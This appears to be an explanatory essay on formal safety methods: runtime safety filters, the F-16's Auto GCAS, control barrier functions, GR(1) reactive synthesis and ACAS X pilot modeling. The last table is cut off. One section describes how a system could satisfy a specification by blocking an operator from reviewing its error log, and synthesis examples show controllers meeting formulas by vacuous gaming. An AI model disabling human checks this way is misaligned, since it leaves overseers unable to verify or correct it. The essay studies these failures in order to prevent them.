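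The method represents operators in the model only through cost terms that describe what they want from the reservoir. These terms do not predict what an operator will do if she dislikes a plan, so the solver still cannot plan around her. The weights need more care. In ordinary MPC, a person sets how much each aim counts against the others, and the weights stay fixed until a person changes them. Here the program adjusts them during the flood, within a scheme that people designed beforehand, so an operator who wants to know why the gates are opening must also follow how the weights were calculated.

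## Safety filters and the F-16's ground collision avoidance system

When a refinery's MPC program makes a questionable move, the operator has to judge it, perhaps without knowing how the program arrived at it. Engineers who build aircraft and robots often automate part of that judgment by placing a *safety filter* between the controller and the machine. The filter passes a proposed action if it keeps the system safe and otherwise replaces it. Because the filter can be far simpler than the controller it checks, some researchers now want to use one to check a language model's output. The US Air Force has flown such a filter on F-16 fighters since 2014.

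### Main controller, monitor and backup

In the usual design, a main controller operates the machine. It may be a human pilot, an optimizer or a neural network. A backup controller can only bring the machine to safety, for instance by braking a car to a halt. A monitor lets the main controller act as long as the backup could still rescue the machine afterwards. The backup takes over just before a rescue would become impossible.

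Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a US Air Force tutorial, explain why engineers who use a monitor and a backup controller don't have to verify the main controller. If the machine starts in a state from which the backup can rescue it, and the monitor keeps it within such states, it stays safe whatever the main controller commands. The proof doesn't depend on the main controller, so engineers can replace it or make it more complicated without redoing the proof. Testing alone could not give the same assurance. Commercial aviation classes a failure as extremely improbable only if its odds are about one in a billion per flight hour, and a single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours.

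In guaranteed-safe AI terms, the filter treats the main controller as nondeterministic, since the proof covers every action the controller might propose. This requires less caution here than it did with the pedestrians in the earlier example, because the filter can block a pilot's command before the aircraft carries it out, while a car cannot stop a pedestrian from stepping into the road.

Hobbs and colleagues still want designers to have some confidence in the main controller. A filter enforces only the limits that somebody wrote down, and if it has to intervene all the time, the machine is safe but does no useful work.

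The Boeing 777 airliner uses a version of this design, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main controller is complex and highly optimized. A second controller runs alongside it, using simpler control laws from the older 747, and keeps the aircraft within the range of flight that those laws allow.

Engineers normally have to verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. Designers can then use backups that work well but are hard to analyze, such as MPC or neural networks. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

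A filter that switches outright from one controller to another can cause abrupt changes. Near the boundary it may switch back and forth, which wears out moving parts, and a car that could only respond by braking fully would be uncomfortable for most people. The alternative is to change the requested action only as much as safety requires.

### Control barrier functions

A car traveling at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that are within a limit now from states that are safe. A *safe set* contains only states from which the available steering, braking or thrust can keep the system within its limits forever.

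A *control barrier function*, h, describes such a set with a single number, which is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Let the system move according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is its state and u the control action. The filter allows an action if

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive multiplier that the designer chooses. In words, h may fall no faster than α times its present value. Deep inside the set h is large and the condition hardly restricts anything. As h shrinks the restriction tightens, and at the edge h may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks toward zero without reaching it, so a system that starts inside the set stays there.

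To pick an action, the filter solves a small optimization many times a second:

- minimize ‖u − u_req‖²
- subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)
- u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

Here u_req is the action that the main controller requested. If that action satisfies both constraints, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise, it returns the nearest action that satisfies them. This is a quadratic program, like the one Shell's engineers wrote in 1983, but it solves only for the next action, while theirs solved for a whole plan. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, combined the barrier condition with one that draws the system toward a goal, in a single program that gives safety priority.

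Suppose a vehicle moves along a line toward a wall at position 10, and a controller sets its speed u directly. Let h = 10 − x be the remaining distance, and let α = 0.5. Since h falls at the rate u, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(10 − x). At position 6 the speed limit is 2, so if the main controller requests 5, the filter sends 2. If it requests 1, or a speed of 3 away from the wall, the filter changes nothing. The limit drops to 1 at position 8 and to 0.5 at position 9. If the main controller keeps requesting 5 from position 6 onward, the vehicle is at 8.53 after two seconds and 9.97 after ten, and it never hits the wall.

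With α = 2, the limit at position 6 would be 8, and the requested 5 would pass unchanged until the vehicle reached 7.5. A larger multiplier makes the filter intervene later, with less room for error when it does. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents an industrial filter designed around a single number of this kind, which an engineer can adjust to set how aggressively the filter intervenes.

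### What the guarantee assumes

In the equations, the vehicle never reaches the wall. This holds on a real track only if the model is correct, disturbances stay within known bounds, the vehicle has enough control authority to carry out the filter's commands, and its sensors are accurate. The same toy vehicle shows how each assumption can fail.

Suppose a steady tailwind that is missing from the model adds 0.3 to the vehicle's speed. At the wall, the filter commands a speed of zero, but the wind still pushes the vehicle forward at 0.3. If the designers know that the wind never exceeds 0.3, they can lower the speed limit by that amount everywhere, for example from 2 to 1.7 at position 6. This is another use of robust optimization, and it keeps the vehicle safe in any wind up to 0.3.

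The correction creates a new problem near the wall. Beyond position 9.4 the limit is negative, so the vehicle has to drive backward to hold its position, and if it has no reverse gear the optimization has no solution. The filter cannot drop a less important limit, as a refinery controller can, because the wall is its only safety limit. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this conflict between safety and the limits of the machinery in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For systems with linear equations, they derive tests for whether a solution exists throughout a region of states.

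Limited control authority is a larger problem once the vehicle has momentum. If it can lose at most one unit of speed per second, it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop from speed v. At position 6, with 4 units of track left, the highest safe speed is about 2.8. A vehicle already doing 5 there would need 12.5 units to stop. The remaining distance therefore no longer works as a barrier function by itself. For a vehicle moving toward the wall, the right function is h = 2(10 − x) − v², which Hobbs and colleagues derive for a spacecraft with the same equations.

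A faulty position sensor defeats the filter without any sign of trouble. If the sensor reads half a unit short, the filter still allows a speed of 0.25 when the vehicle touches the wall. Slow computing also defeats the filter. With α = 2 and one calculation per second, the filter allows a speed of 5 at position 6, and by the next calculation the vehicle would be at 11, past the wall.

### Auto GCAS

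In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio from another jet. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, Auto GCAS, then rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the average speed of the fall.

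Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the system over almost three decades. The pilot is the main controller. The system uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map to predict the path a recovery would follow. It starts the recovery when that path, with a buffer added, touches the terrain. It rolls the aircraft to wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

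Auto GCAS therefore follows the filter pattern, but it does not optimize online. Its designers chose one fixed maneuver over a trajectory computed for each emergency because they could verify it beforehand, the aircraft's modest computers could handle it, and pilots recognized it from training. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots think well of the system. A sister system for avoiding midair collisions considers nine maneuvers. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that neither system contains machine learning. The F-16's record is good evidence for monitors with simple backups, but it has little bearing on barrier functions or learned filters.

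The developers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. Because the first two requirements take priority, the system does not act during landing or aerial refueling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The developers accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes so that it would not cause any. For example, if the navigation unit failed and Auto GCAS acted anyway, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

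Timing was harder to specify, because a recovery that starts too early takes the aircraft away from a pilot who is flying low on purpose. The engineers measured timing by the seconds left until a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. After each run they rated the timing, their own anxiety and how aggressive the maneuver was. The engineers used these data to set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. They do not count an activation with less time remaining as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

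That figure is nearly all the system contains about the pilot's behavior. The system has no variable for whether he is conscious, what he intends or how he might react to being overruled, and it uses his failure to act as the sign that something is wrong. The engineers reduced the judgment of ordinary pilots to a number that anyone can inspect.

Like an operator, the pilot can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or select a setting for low flying that has smaller buffers and protects him less. The developers of Auto GCAS had reason to fear that pilots would disable it, as refinery operators did with controllers they distrusted. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The developers responded by making false alarms very rare, and the off switch also increased pilots' trust.

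### The F-16 record

Flight testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Even if those recoveries were a fair sample of real emergencies, they would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 560, with 95 percent confidence.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest count on an Air Force page. The manufacturer Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, because one aircraft carried two people. The head of the company's Israeli subsidiary said in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* that the system had saved at least that many.

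These are confirmed cases. The Air Force Safety Center reviews each possible save, which can take up to three months, according to a spokesman whose remarks Asia Times reported. Reviewers still have to judge what would have happened without the system. In the Arizona case, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself, but he had so little time left that he seems unlikely to have recovered alone.

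A count of saves also leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such accidents, but the 98 percent figure describes what the system should be able to do. A better test is to compare its record with the forecast that Edwards Air Force Base published before the system entered service, which was that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life. The system has already saved more people than forecast and nearly as many aircraft. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install the system on two of its own aircraft types, which suggests that it finds the record persuasive.

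A safety filter depends on the equipment around it, as Taiwan's experience shows. Its older F-16s have analog flight controls, which Auto GCAS cannot use directly, so the upgrade took years to develop. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness in a hard maneuver, and his F-16 fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's calls roused him. The next month another F-16, which still lacked the system, crashed into the sea. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming that crash on the missing system. He said Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and could have done nothing if that computer had failed.

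### Filters for larger systems

Barrier functions have since flown on an F-16 too. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified for experiments. The filter enforced limits on altitude, position and g-force while a pilot tried to break them. The plant model had eight variables, including roll, pitch, altitude and position. It treated the aircraft as a single point and left out the wind.

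The exact method of finding the largest safe set works through a grid of all possible states, and eight variables are already a lot for it. With 100 values per variable, the grid has 10^16 points, and it would have 10^26 for the 13 variables the same team used to model a small quadrotor drone. Singletary and colleagues avoid the grid by simulating a backup maneuver from the aircraft's present state, much as Auto GCAS does. If the simulated path stays within every limit and ends in a state already known to be safe, the present state is also safe. The smallest margin along that path serves as h.

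Their filter does not solve the small optimization either. That would require working out how h changes with every variable, a calculation that grows quickly with the size of the model. Instead it blends two commands,

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β is a positive number that sets how late the backup fades in. Far from any limit λ is close to zero and the pilot flies the aircraft. At the edge of the safe set λ is 1 and the backup, a level turn through 180 degrees, has full control.

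Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed between an artificial floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, and it turned away from a virtual fence while the pilot tried to bank through it. The g-force exceeded its limit of 4 by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model. When the pilot kept pushing toward an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down. Giving the backup more authority would have reduced the bobbing, but the team preferred to leave that authority with the pilot. Singletary runs a company that develops such filters, and 14 test points are few, but the paper plots the overshoots and the bobbing. The filter also stopped the quadrotor, which was flying at more than 100 kilometers an hour, before it crossed a virtual fence.

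Other researchers train a neural network as the barrier function. A network can describe a safe set of almost any shape, but researchers must then prove that it satisfies the barrier condition at every state, which usually takes the most computation. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces the exact condition with simpler linear ones that imply it. The method can verify larger networks than exact solvers could, but it may fail to confirm some valid ones. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) presents a verifiable filter that needs no model of the system, but leaves high-dimensional, continuous control to future work.

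*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) makes the most ambitious claim about handling many variables, but the claim depends on the system being monotone, meaning that a state that starts higher than another in every variable stays at least as high. A chain of water tanks is monotone because more water upstream never means less downstream. For such systems, the proof reduces to a finite number of checks at the boundary of the safe set, and the amount of data needed need not grow exponentially with the number of variables. A banking aircraft is not monotone, because its lift points less directly upward whichever way it rolls.

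Learning can also speed up a filter that engineers have already proved correct. Wabersich and colleagues trained an approximation of their filter for machines on which the full calculation would be too slow, and they state that the formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

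## Controllers generated from logical specifications

Engineers designed the recovery maneuver of Auto GCAS by hand and then tested it, whereas in *reactive synthesis* an algorithm designs the controller. People write a specification that states what they assume about the controller's environment and what the controller must guarantee. The algorithm then builds a controller that keeps the guarantees in every environment that meets the assumptions, or reports that no such controller exists. The controller is correct by construction, so nobody has to verify it against the specification. People still have to check the specification, because a controller can satisfy it in ways they never intended.

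### Always and infinitely often

Authors usually write such specifications in *linear temporal logic*, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. G p means that p is true now and always will be. F p means that p is true now or at some later moment. GF p means that at every moment, p is true then or will be later, so p is true infinitely often.

*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a lift. The environment presses the buttons and the controller moves the lift. Provided that each request stays on until the lift reaches that floor, the lift must move at most one floor at a time and eventually serve every request. The limit on movement is a *safety* property, which means that any violation happens at a definite moment. Serving every request is a *liveness* property, which no finite record can show to be violated, since the lift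 may still come. This requirement sets no deadline, so the lift can meet it after any finite delay.

### A game against the environment

The logician Alonzo Church first posed the synthesis problem, and Büchi and Landweber solved a version of it in the 1960s using infinite games. Pnueli (2006) recounts in *Synthesis of Designs* that Wolper and Emerson took a simpler approach around 1981. They looked for any course of events that satisfied the specification and extracted a program from it. Such a program may work only if requests arrive at convenient times, but the environment determines when they arrive.

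Later researchers therefore returned to treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs, such as button presses, and the controller responds with outputs. The controller wins if the endless sequence of rounds satisfies the specification. A strategy that wins whatever the environment does is a controller that meets the specification.

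The algorithm works backward to find the states from which the controller can force a visit to a goal. It marks the goal states, then adds every state in which the controller can respond to each possible input in a way that leads to a marked state. It repeats this second step until there are no more states to add. For GF p, the controller must also be able to force another visit after each one.

For general temporal logic, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length n of the specification, growing roughly like 2^(2^n). At n = 5 that is about 4 billion, and at n = 10 it has 309 digits. According to Bloem and colleagues, this result led people to regard synthesis as hopeless and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

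Synthesis became practical with a restricted class of specifications called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Their core has the form

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

If all the assumptions are true infinitely often, then all the guarantees must be true infinitely often. The specification's author can also add safety rules to both the assumptions and the guarantees. The algorithm needs on the order of m·n·N² steps, where m and n are the numbers of assumptions and guarantees, N is the number of states, and each step handles a whole set of states at once. This is far less than a double exponential, but N doubles with every on/off signal the author adds.

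A GR(1) controller works toward each guarantee in turn. In each state it either moves closer to satisfying the next guarantee q or stays in a region where one of the assumptions p remains false. It needs the second option because the environment may stall, and then the controller can only wait.

### The AMBA bus arbiter

Earlier work on synthesis had handled only toy examples, such as traffic lights. Bloem and colleagues applied GR(1) to part of an industrial standard, the AMBA high-performance bus from the chip designer ARM. The bus connects processor cores, memory and other devices on a chip. Up to 16 devices, called masters, can request the bus, and an arbiter decides which may use it next.

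The specification has four assumptions and eleven guarantees. One assumption is that the devices answering the masters are ready infinitely often, because a device that was never ready would lock the bus. One guarantee forbids starting a new access during a locked burst of four transfers. To keep the specification simple, Bloem and colleagues left out longer bursts and an optional feature that lets a device split a burst.

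Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The standard allows up to sixteen. The circuit for ten masters was about a hundred times larger than a manual design, whose size hardly depends on the number of masters. It still worked without problems when the researchers connected it to masters and other devices they had written by hand.

The wording of a specification strongly affects how much computation synthesis requires. Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010), in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, wrote a specification for the same bus that is more complete and quicker to synthesize. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) also reports efficient synthesis of the arbiter, using a newer tool, Slugs.

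ARM's standard does not require the arbiter to be fair. Bloem and colleagues added a guarantee that any master that keeps requesting the bus eventually gets it, because otherwise the arbiter would not have to serve any master. A human designer would probably have met this requirement without being told, as with the missing salt limit in Dantzig's diet. ARM's help desk, which was outside the project, read a draft of the specification and quickly found some errors. Bloem and colleagues offer this as anecdotal evidence that people without training in formal methods can understand the formulas.

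### A robot that blocks the door

An invented example shows how a controller can satisfy a specification without doing the job. A robot delivers parcels through a door that it cannot open. Its author writes

GF open → GF deliver

meaning that if the door opens infinitely often, the robot delivers infinitely often. In each round the door moves first. If it is open, the robot may deliver a parcel or hang back. If it is shut, the robot may stand clear or lean against it, and a door with the robot leaning against it cannot open in the next round. The table compares two robots, both of which start in front of a shut door.

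| | Robot that stands clear | Robot that leans |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Door shut, robot waits | Door shut, robot leans on it |
| Round 2 | Door opens, robot delivers | Door cannot open, robot leans on it |
| Later rounds | Robot delivers whenever the door opens | Same as round 2, forever |
| GF open | True if the door keeps opening | False |
| GF deliver | True if the door keeps opening | False |
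| GF open → GF deliver | True | True |

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The leaning robot makes the first part false, so the implication is true even though the robot never delivers anything, and a proof that the robot meets its specification would be valid.

Applying the GR(1) algorithm to this game by hand shows that it does not favor the useful robot. The algorithm collects the states from which the robot can keep the door from opening, either until it makes a delivery or forever. "Door shut, standing clear" and "door shut, leaning" enter this collection at the same stage, because a robot that stands clear can deliver as soon as the door opens and a robot that leans can keep the door shut. The rules for extracting a controller allow either behavior, so which one results may depend on an incidental detail of the program.

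Existing synthesis tools can return controllers that satisfy a specification by making its assumption about the environment false. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) placed two robots in a maze of six cells. The controlled robot had to keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that the other robot kept visiting the remaining two. Both had to pass through the same middle cells. The synthesis tool Slugs produced a strategy in which the controlled robot waits for the other to leave its home corner, then moves into that corner and stays there forever. If the other robot does not set off at once, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead. Either way, the other robot cannot keep visiting both its corners, so the assumption is false and the controlled robot satisfies the specification.

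Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win provided that no player gets hurt. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes. The coach would be knowingly cheating the owners, whereas Slugs has no representation of the specification's author or her wishes and arrives at the same kind of strategy by searching for anything that makes the formula true.

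### Remedies

No controller can satisfy a specification that requires both the door to keep opening and the robot to keep delivering, because the door may stay shut even if the robot stands clear.

GR(1) tools normally use a stricter reading of the implication, under which the controller must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues illustrate the difference with another arbiter. It may assume that requests arrive infinitely often and that no request repeats before a grant, and it must grant each request in the next step. Under the plain implication, the arbiter can satisfy the specification by granting nothing, because the environment cannot then meet both assumptions. The stricter reading rules this out because the arbiter breaks its guarantee one step after the first request.

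If the guarantee requires only that a grant come eventually, the arbiter can again refuse every request, since it never breaks the guarantee at any particular moment. The robot's requirement to deliver is also a liveness property, so the strict reading does not prevent the robot from leaning on the door. The strict reading also rejects some specifications that the plain implication accepts. The 2011 paper on GR(1) describes this as an advantage, since people writing specifications should know if a controller can win only by breaking its own safety rules.

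Another approach is to test the assumptions before synthesis. The tool swaps the roles of controller and environment and checks whether the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the controller does. If it can, no controller can win by making them false. The door fails this test because the robot can hold it shut. Bloem and colleagues call the condition rather strong, and it would reject the robot's specification even though a good controller exists.

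Majumdar and colleagues instead change what counts as an acceptable controller. They require it to be *non-conflicting*, which means that after any finite number of rounds the environment must still be able to meet the assumptions made about it. This rules out a robot that leans on the door forever but allows one that stands clear. Temporal logic cannot express the requirement as one more formula, because it describes what happens in a single course of events, and the requirement concerns what could still happen. Majumdar and colleagues therefore wrote a new algorithm. In the door example, it ranks states by the number of moves needed to reach a possible delivery. A leaning robot would first have to step back, so standing clear ranks better and the controller chooses it. In the maze, the algorithm produced a controller that makes the robot wait for the other to pass.

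The new algorithm nests four repeated computations, one more than the ordinary algorithm, but the computation it needs in the worst case still grows with the square of the number of states. The method relies on the environment to meet the assumptions made about it whenever the controller allows. A robot that leaned on the door for 1,000 rounds, stood clear for one and kept repeating this cycle would still satisfy the definition, because the door could open infinitely often. The published algorithm would not produce this behavior, but anyone who wants prompt deliveries has to include that requirement in the specification.

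Even a cooperative controller may behave badly when an assumption fails for reasons outside its control. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues imagine an air traffic system that must meet its deadlines as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the specification no longer requires anything, and the system may serve none of them. Robust synthesis addresses this by requiring that small violations of the assumptions cause only small violations of the guarantees. Someone must define what counts as small, and existing versions optimize only for the worst case. Li and colleagues proposed a controller that monitors for behavior that could make it fail and alerts a human operator a set number of steps in advance. This works only where an operator is available.

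Some methods assume that the other parts of a system pursue known goals and will not harm the controller unless they gain by it. These methods require a model of those goals, and their guarantees may fail if another part behaves differently. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compared eleven approaches and found none that produced controllers that were correct and cooperative, stayed useful after an assumption failed, and still tried to meet their specifications when success was not certain.

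### Impossible and empty specifications

If the designer leaves out the assumption and writes only GF deliver, the specification is *unrealizable*: no controller can meet it, because the door may stay shut forever. Some tools help by producing a *counterstrategy*, a way for the environment to respond to any controller so that the specification fails. Others extract a small set of requirements that conflict on their own.

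A tool can also propose the missing assumption. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) describes a method that starts by assuming *strong fairness* for every environment move, meaning that if the environment has infinitely many chances to make the move, it makes it infinitely often. The method then drops these assumptions one at a time, as long as a winning controller still exists. In the door example, the only assumption left is that if the robot stands clear infinitely often, the door opens infinitely often.

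This wording also rules out the leaning robot. That robot never gives the door a chance to open, so the assumption stays true while the deliveries stop, which makes the implication false. The author could have prevented the problem by assuming only what the door does when nobody is holding it shut. However, GR(1) cannot express a conditional assumption of this kind, so she would need an algorithm that takes more computation. The tool also cannot check whether the real door behaves as the assumption says.

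An *empty* or vacuous specification is one that a controller satisfies only because no environment can meet the assumptions. The 2011 paper gives an example with two counters. The environment must keep increasing a number that cannot exceed 10, and the controller must keep increasing one that cannot exceed 5, so both must eventually fail. The controller satisfies this specification under the plain implication, but not under the strict reading, because it fails first. If the limits are exchanged, the environment fails first and the controller satisfies the strict reading too. Its guarantee is then worthless, because it applies only in environments that cannot exist. Swapping the roles of the environment and the controller would reveal the mistake.

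*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes further checks that identify positions from which the controller can falsify safety assumptions, and assumptions that the designer could drop. The designer compares the results with what she expected, so the checks depend on her knowing what she meant. The check for falsified assumptions would also miss the leaning robot, because the assumption about the door is a liveness property, not a safety property.

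In the experience of Bloem and colleagues, a mistake in a specification is obvious at once, because either no controller exists or the controller behaves nonsensically, but the cause is much harder to find. They were working on a bus arbiter, whose correct behavior they understood well. A reviewer who could not tell sensible behavior from nonsense would not notice the second kind of failure.

### When a person is part of an assumption

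If opening the robot's door is a caretaker's job, the leaning robot wins by stopping her from doing it, even though the formula contains only the variable "open" and no variable for her. This limits the protection described earlier, that a solver cannot plan to influence a person if its equations contain no variable for her. Leaving out her thoughts and habits is not enough if an assumption refers to something she does.

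The same could happen with an operator. Suppose a specification reads, "if the operator keeps reviewing the error log, the system keeps correcting its errors." The system could satisfy it by making the log impossible to open. To do this, it would need only a model in which its actions affect whether the operator can read the log, not a theory of her psychology.

For guaranteed-safe AI, the risk depends on how people write the specification. If a limit on harm must hold whatever people do, the AI system gains nothing by preventing them from acting. But a guarantee that holds only if staff keep checking the system gives it something to gain by preventing the checks, and a verifier could return a valid proof for a system that does so. Reviewers would have to ask whether the AI system could make any of the assumptions false.

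Swapping the roles answers that question automatically for a small game, but the method needs a complete list of states and moves. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that reactive synthesis is impractical for open-ended settings because it requires explicit, finite models and an exhaustive search of large state spaces. He proposes that AI agents learn models that a verifier can analyze and that language models draft the specifications. He presents this as a research agenda and reports no working system.

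## Aircraft collision avoidance and the modeled pilot

When two airliners come dangerously close, a device in the cockpit tells the pilots to climb or descend. The device does not fly the aircraft, so its advice helps only if the pilots follow it in time. Computing the best advice therefore requires a mathematical model of the pilot. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed to succeed the present device, contains such a model, so its solver, unlike the one in a refinery, accounts for how a person may respond.

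### From rules to a table

The current collision avoidance system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. Congress mandated it after midair collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people, and large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry it. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe its rules in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close to each other, it calculates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates the aircraft at a quarter of gravity. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the lowest climb or descent rate that gives enough.

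Pilots do not always react that way. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS issued a climb advisory to one crew and a descend advisory to the other. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and his coauthors say that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the first crew was not complying and directing the other crew to climb. Engineers later added a rule for that situation.

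By 2010, TCAS had accumulated many rules, and Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) noted in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* that nobody could still justify some of them. They proposed that engineers should model aircraft, sensors and pilots, agree on how to measure performance, and let a computer work out the advice. They also foresaw that certification would be difficult because an engineer might not be able to understand the resulting logic by reading it. Confidence in the logic would have to rest partly on the method that produced it.

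ACAS X follows this proposal. A computer on the ground calculates a table that assigns a penalty to every possible piece of advice in every situation. The aircraft estimates its situation once a second and looks up the advice with the lowest penalty.

### States, advisories and costs

The calculation uses a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken, and depends on them by chance. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, describe an early version in full. Seven variables make up its state:

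- the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft
- the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (two variables)
- the advisory on display and the pilot's response to it
- the horizontal distance, the relative horizontal speed and the direction of approach

The system's possible actions are to issue no advisory or to advise the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. It can later strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute, weaken it again, reverse its direction or withdraw it. Random accelerations disturb both aircraft, but when a pilot is following an advisory, that pilot's aircraft accelerates vertically as the advisory requires.

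A near midair collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.01 for a new alert or a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthening. Each second without an alert earns a reward of one millionth, which favors ending alerts once the danger has passed. With these values, issuing up to 100 unnecessary alerts is worthwhile if it prevents one near midair collision.

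The solver minimizes the expected total cost. It works backward from the moment when the aircraft are horizontally closest, because at that moment the cost depends only on their vertical separation. With k seconds left, the cost of taking action a in state s is

J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min J_{k−1}(s′, a′)

where C is the immediate cost and T is the probability of moving to state s′. The sum runs over all the next states, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available there. Once the solver has the costs for one second before closest approach, it can calculate those for two seconds, then three, and so on. This method, called *dynamic programming*, takes account of every possible course of events without listing them. Kochenderfer and his coauthors reported in 2012 that the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

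In one simulated encounter that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer describe, the system advised the pilot to descend because that advisory had the lowest expected cost, at 0.044, compared with 0.046 for no advisory and 0.055 for a climb advisory.

### A two-step example

An invented example with two seconds left shows how the pilot model affects the advice. The sky is divided into layers, and two aircraft collide if they are in the same layer when time runs out. The intruder stays in its layer. Each second without an advisory, the pilot's own aircraft stays in its layer with probability 1/2 and drifts up or down one layer with probability 1/4 each. A pilot who follows an advisory moves exactly one layer in the advised direction. The penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each second an advisory is displayed.

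The table gives the expected costs for a pilot who always follows advice and for one who has a one-half chance of following it each second, independent of the other seconds. When the aircraft are one layer apart, the advisory is to move away.

| Situation | Action | Pilot always follows | Pilot follows half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second left, same layer | Silence | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 second left, same layer | Advisory | 0.010 | 0.260 |
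| 1 second left, one layer apart | Silence | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 second left, one layer apart | Advisory | 0.010 | 0.135 |
| 2 seconds left, same layer | Silence | 0.010 | 0.198 |
| 2 seconds left, same layer | Advisory | 0.020 | 0.176 |

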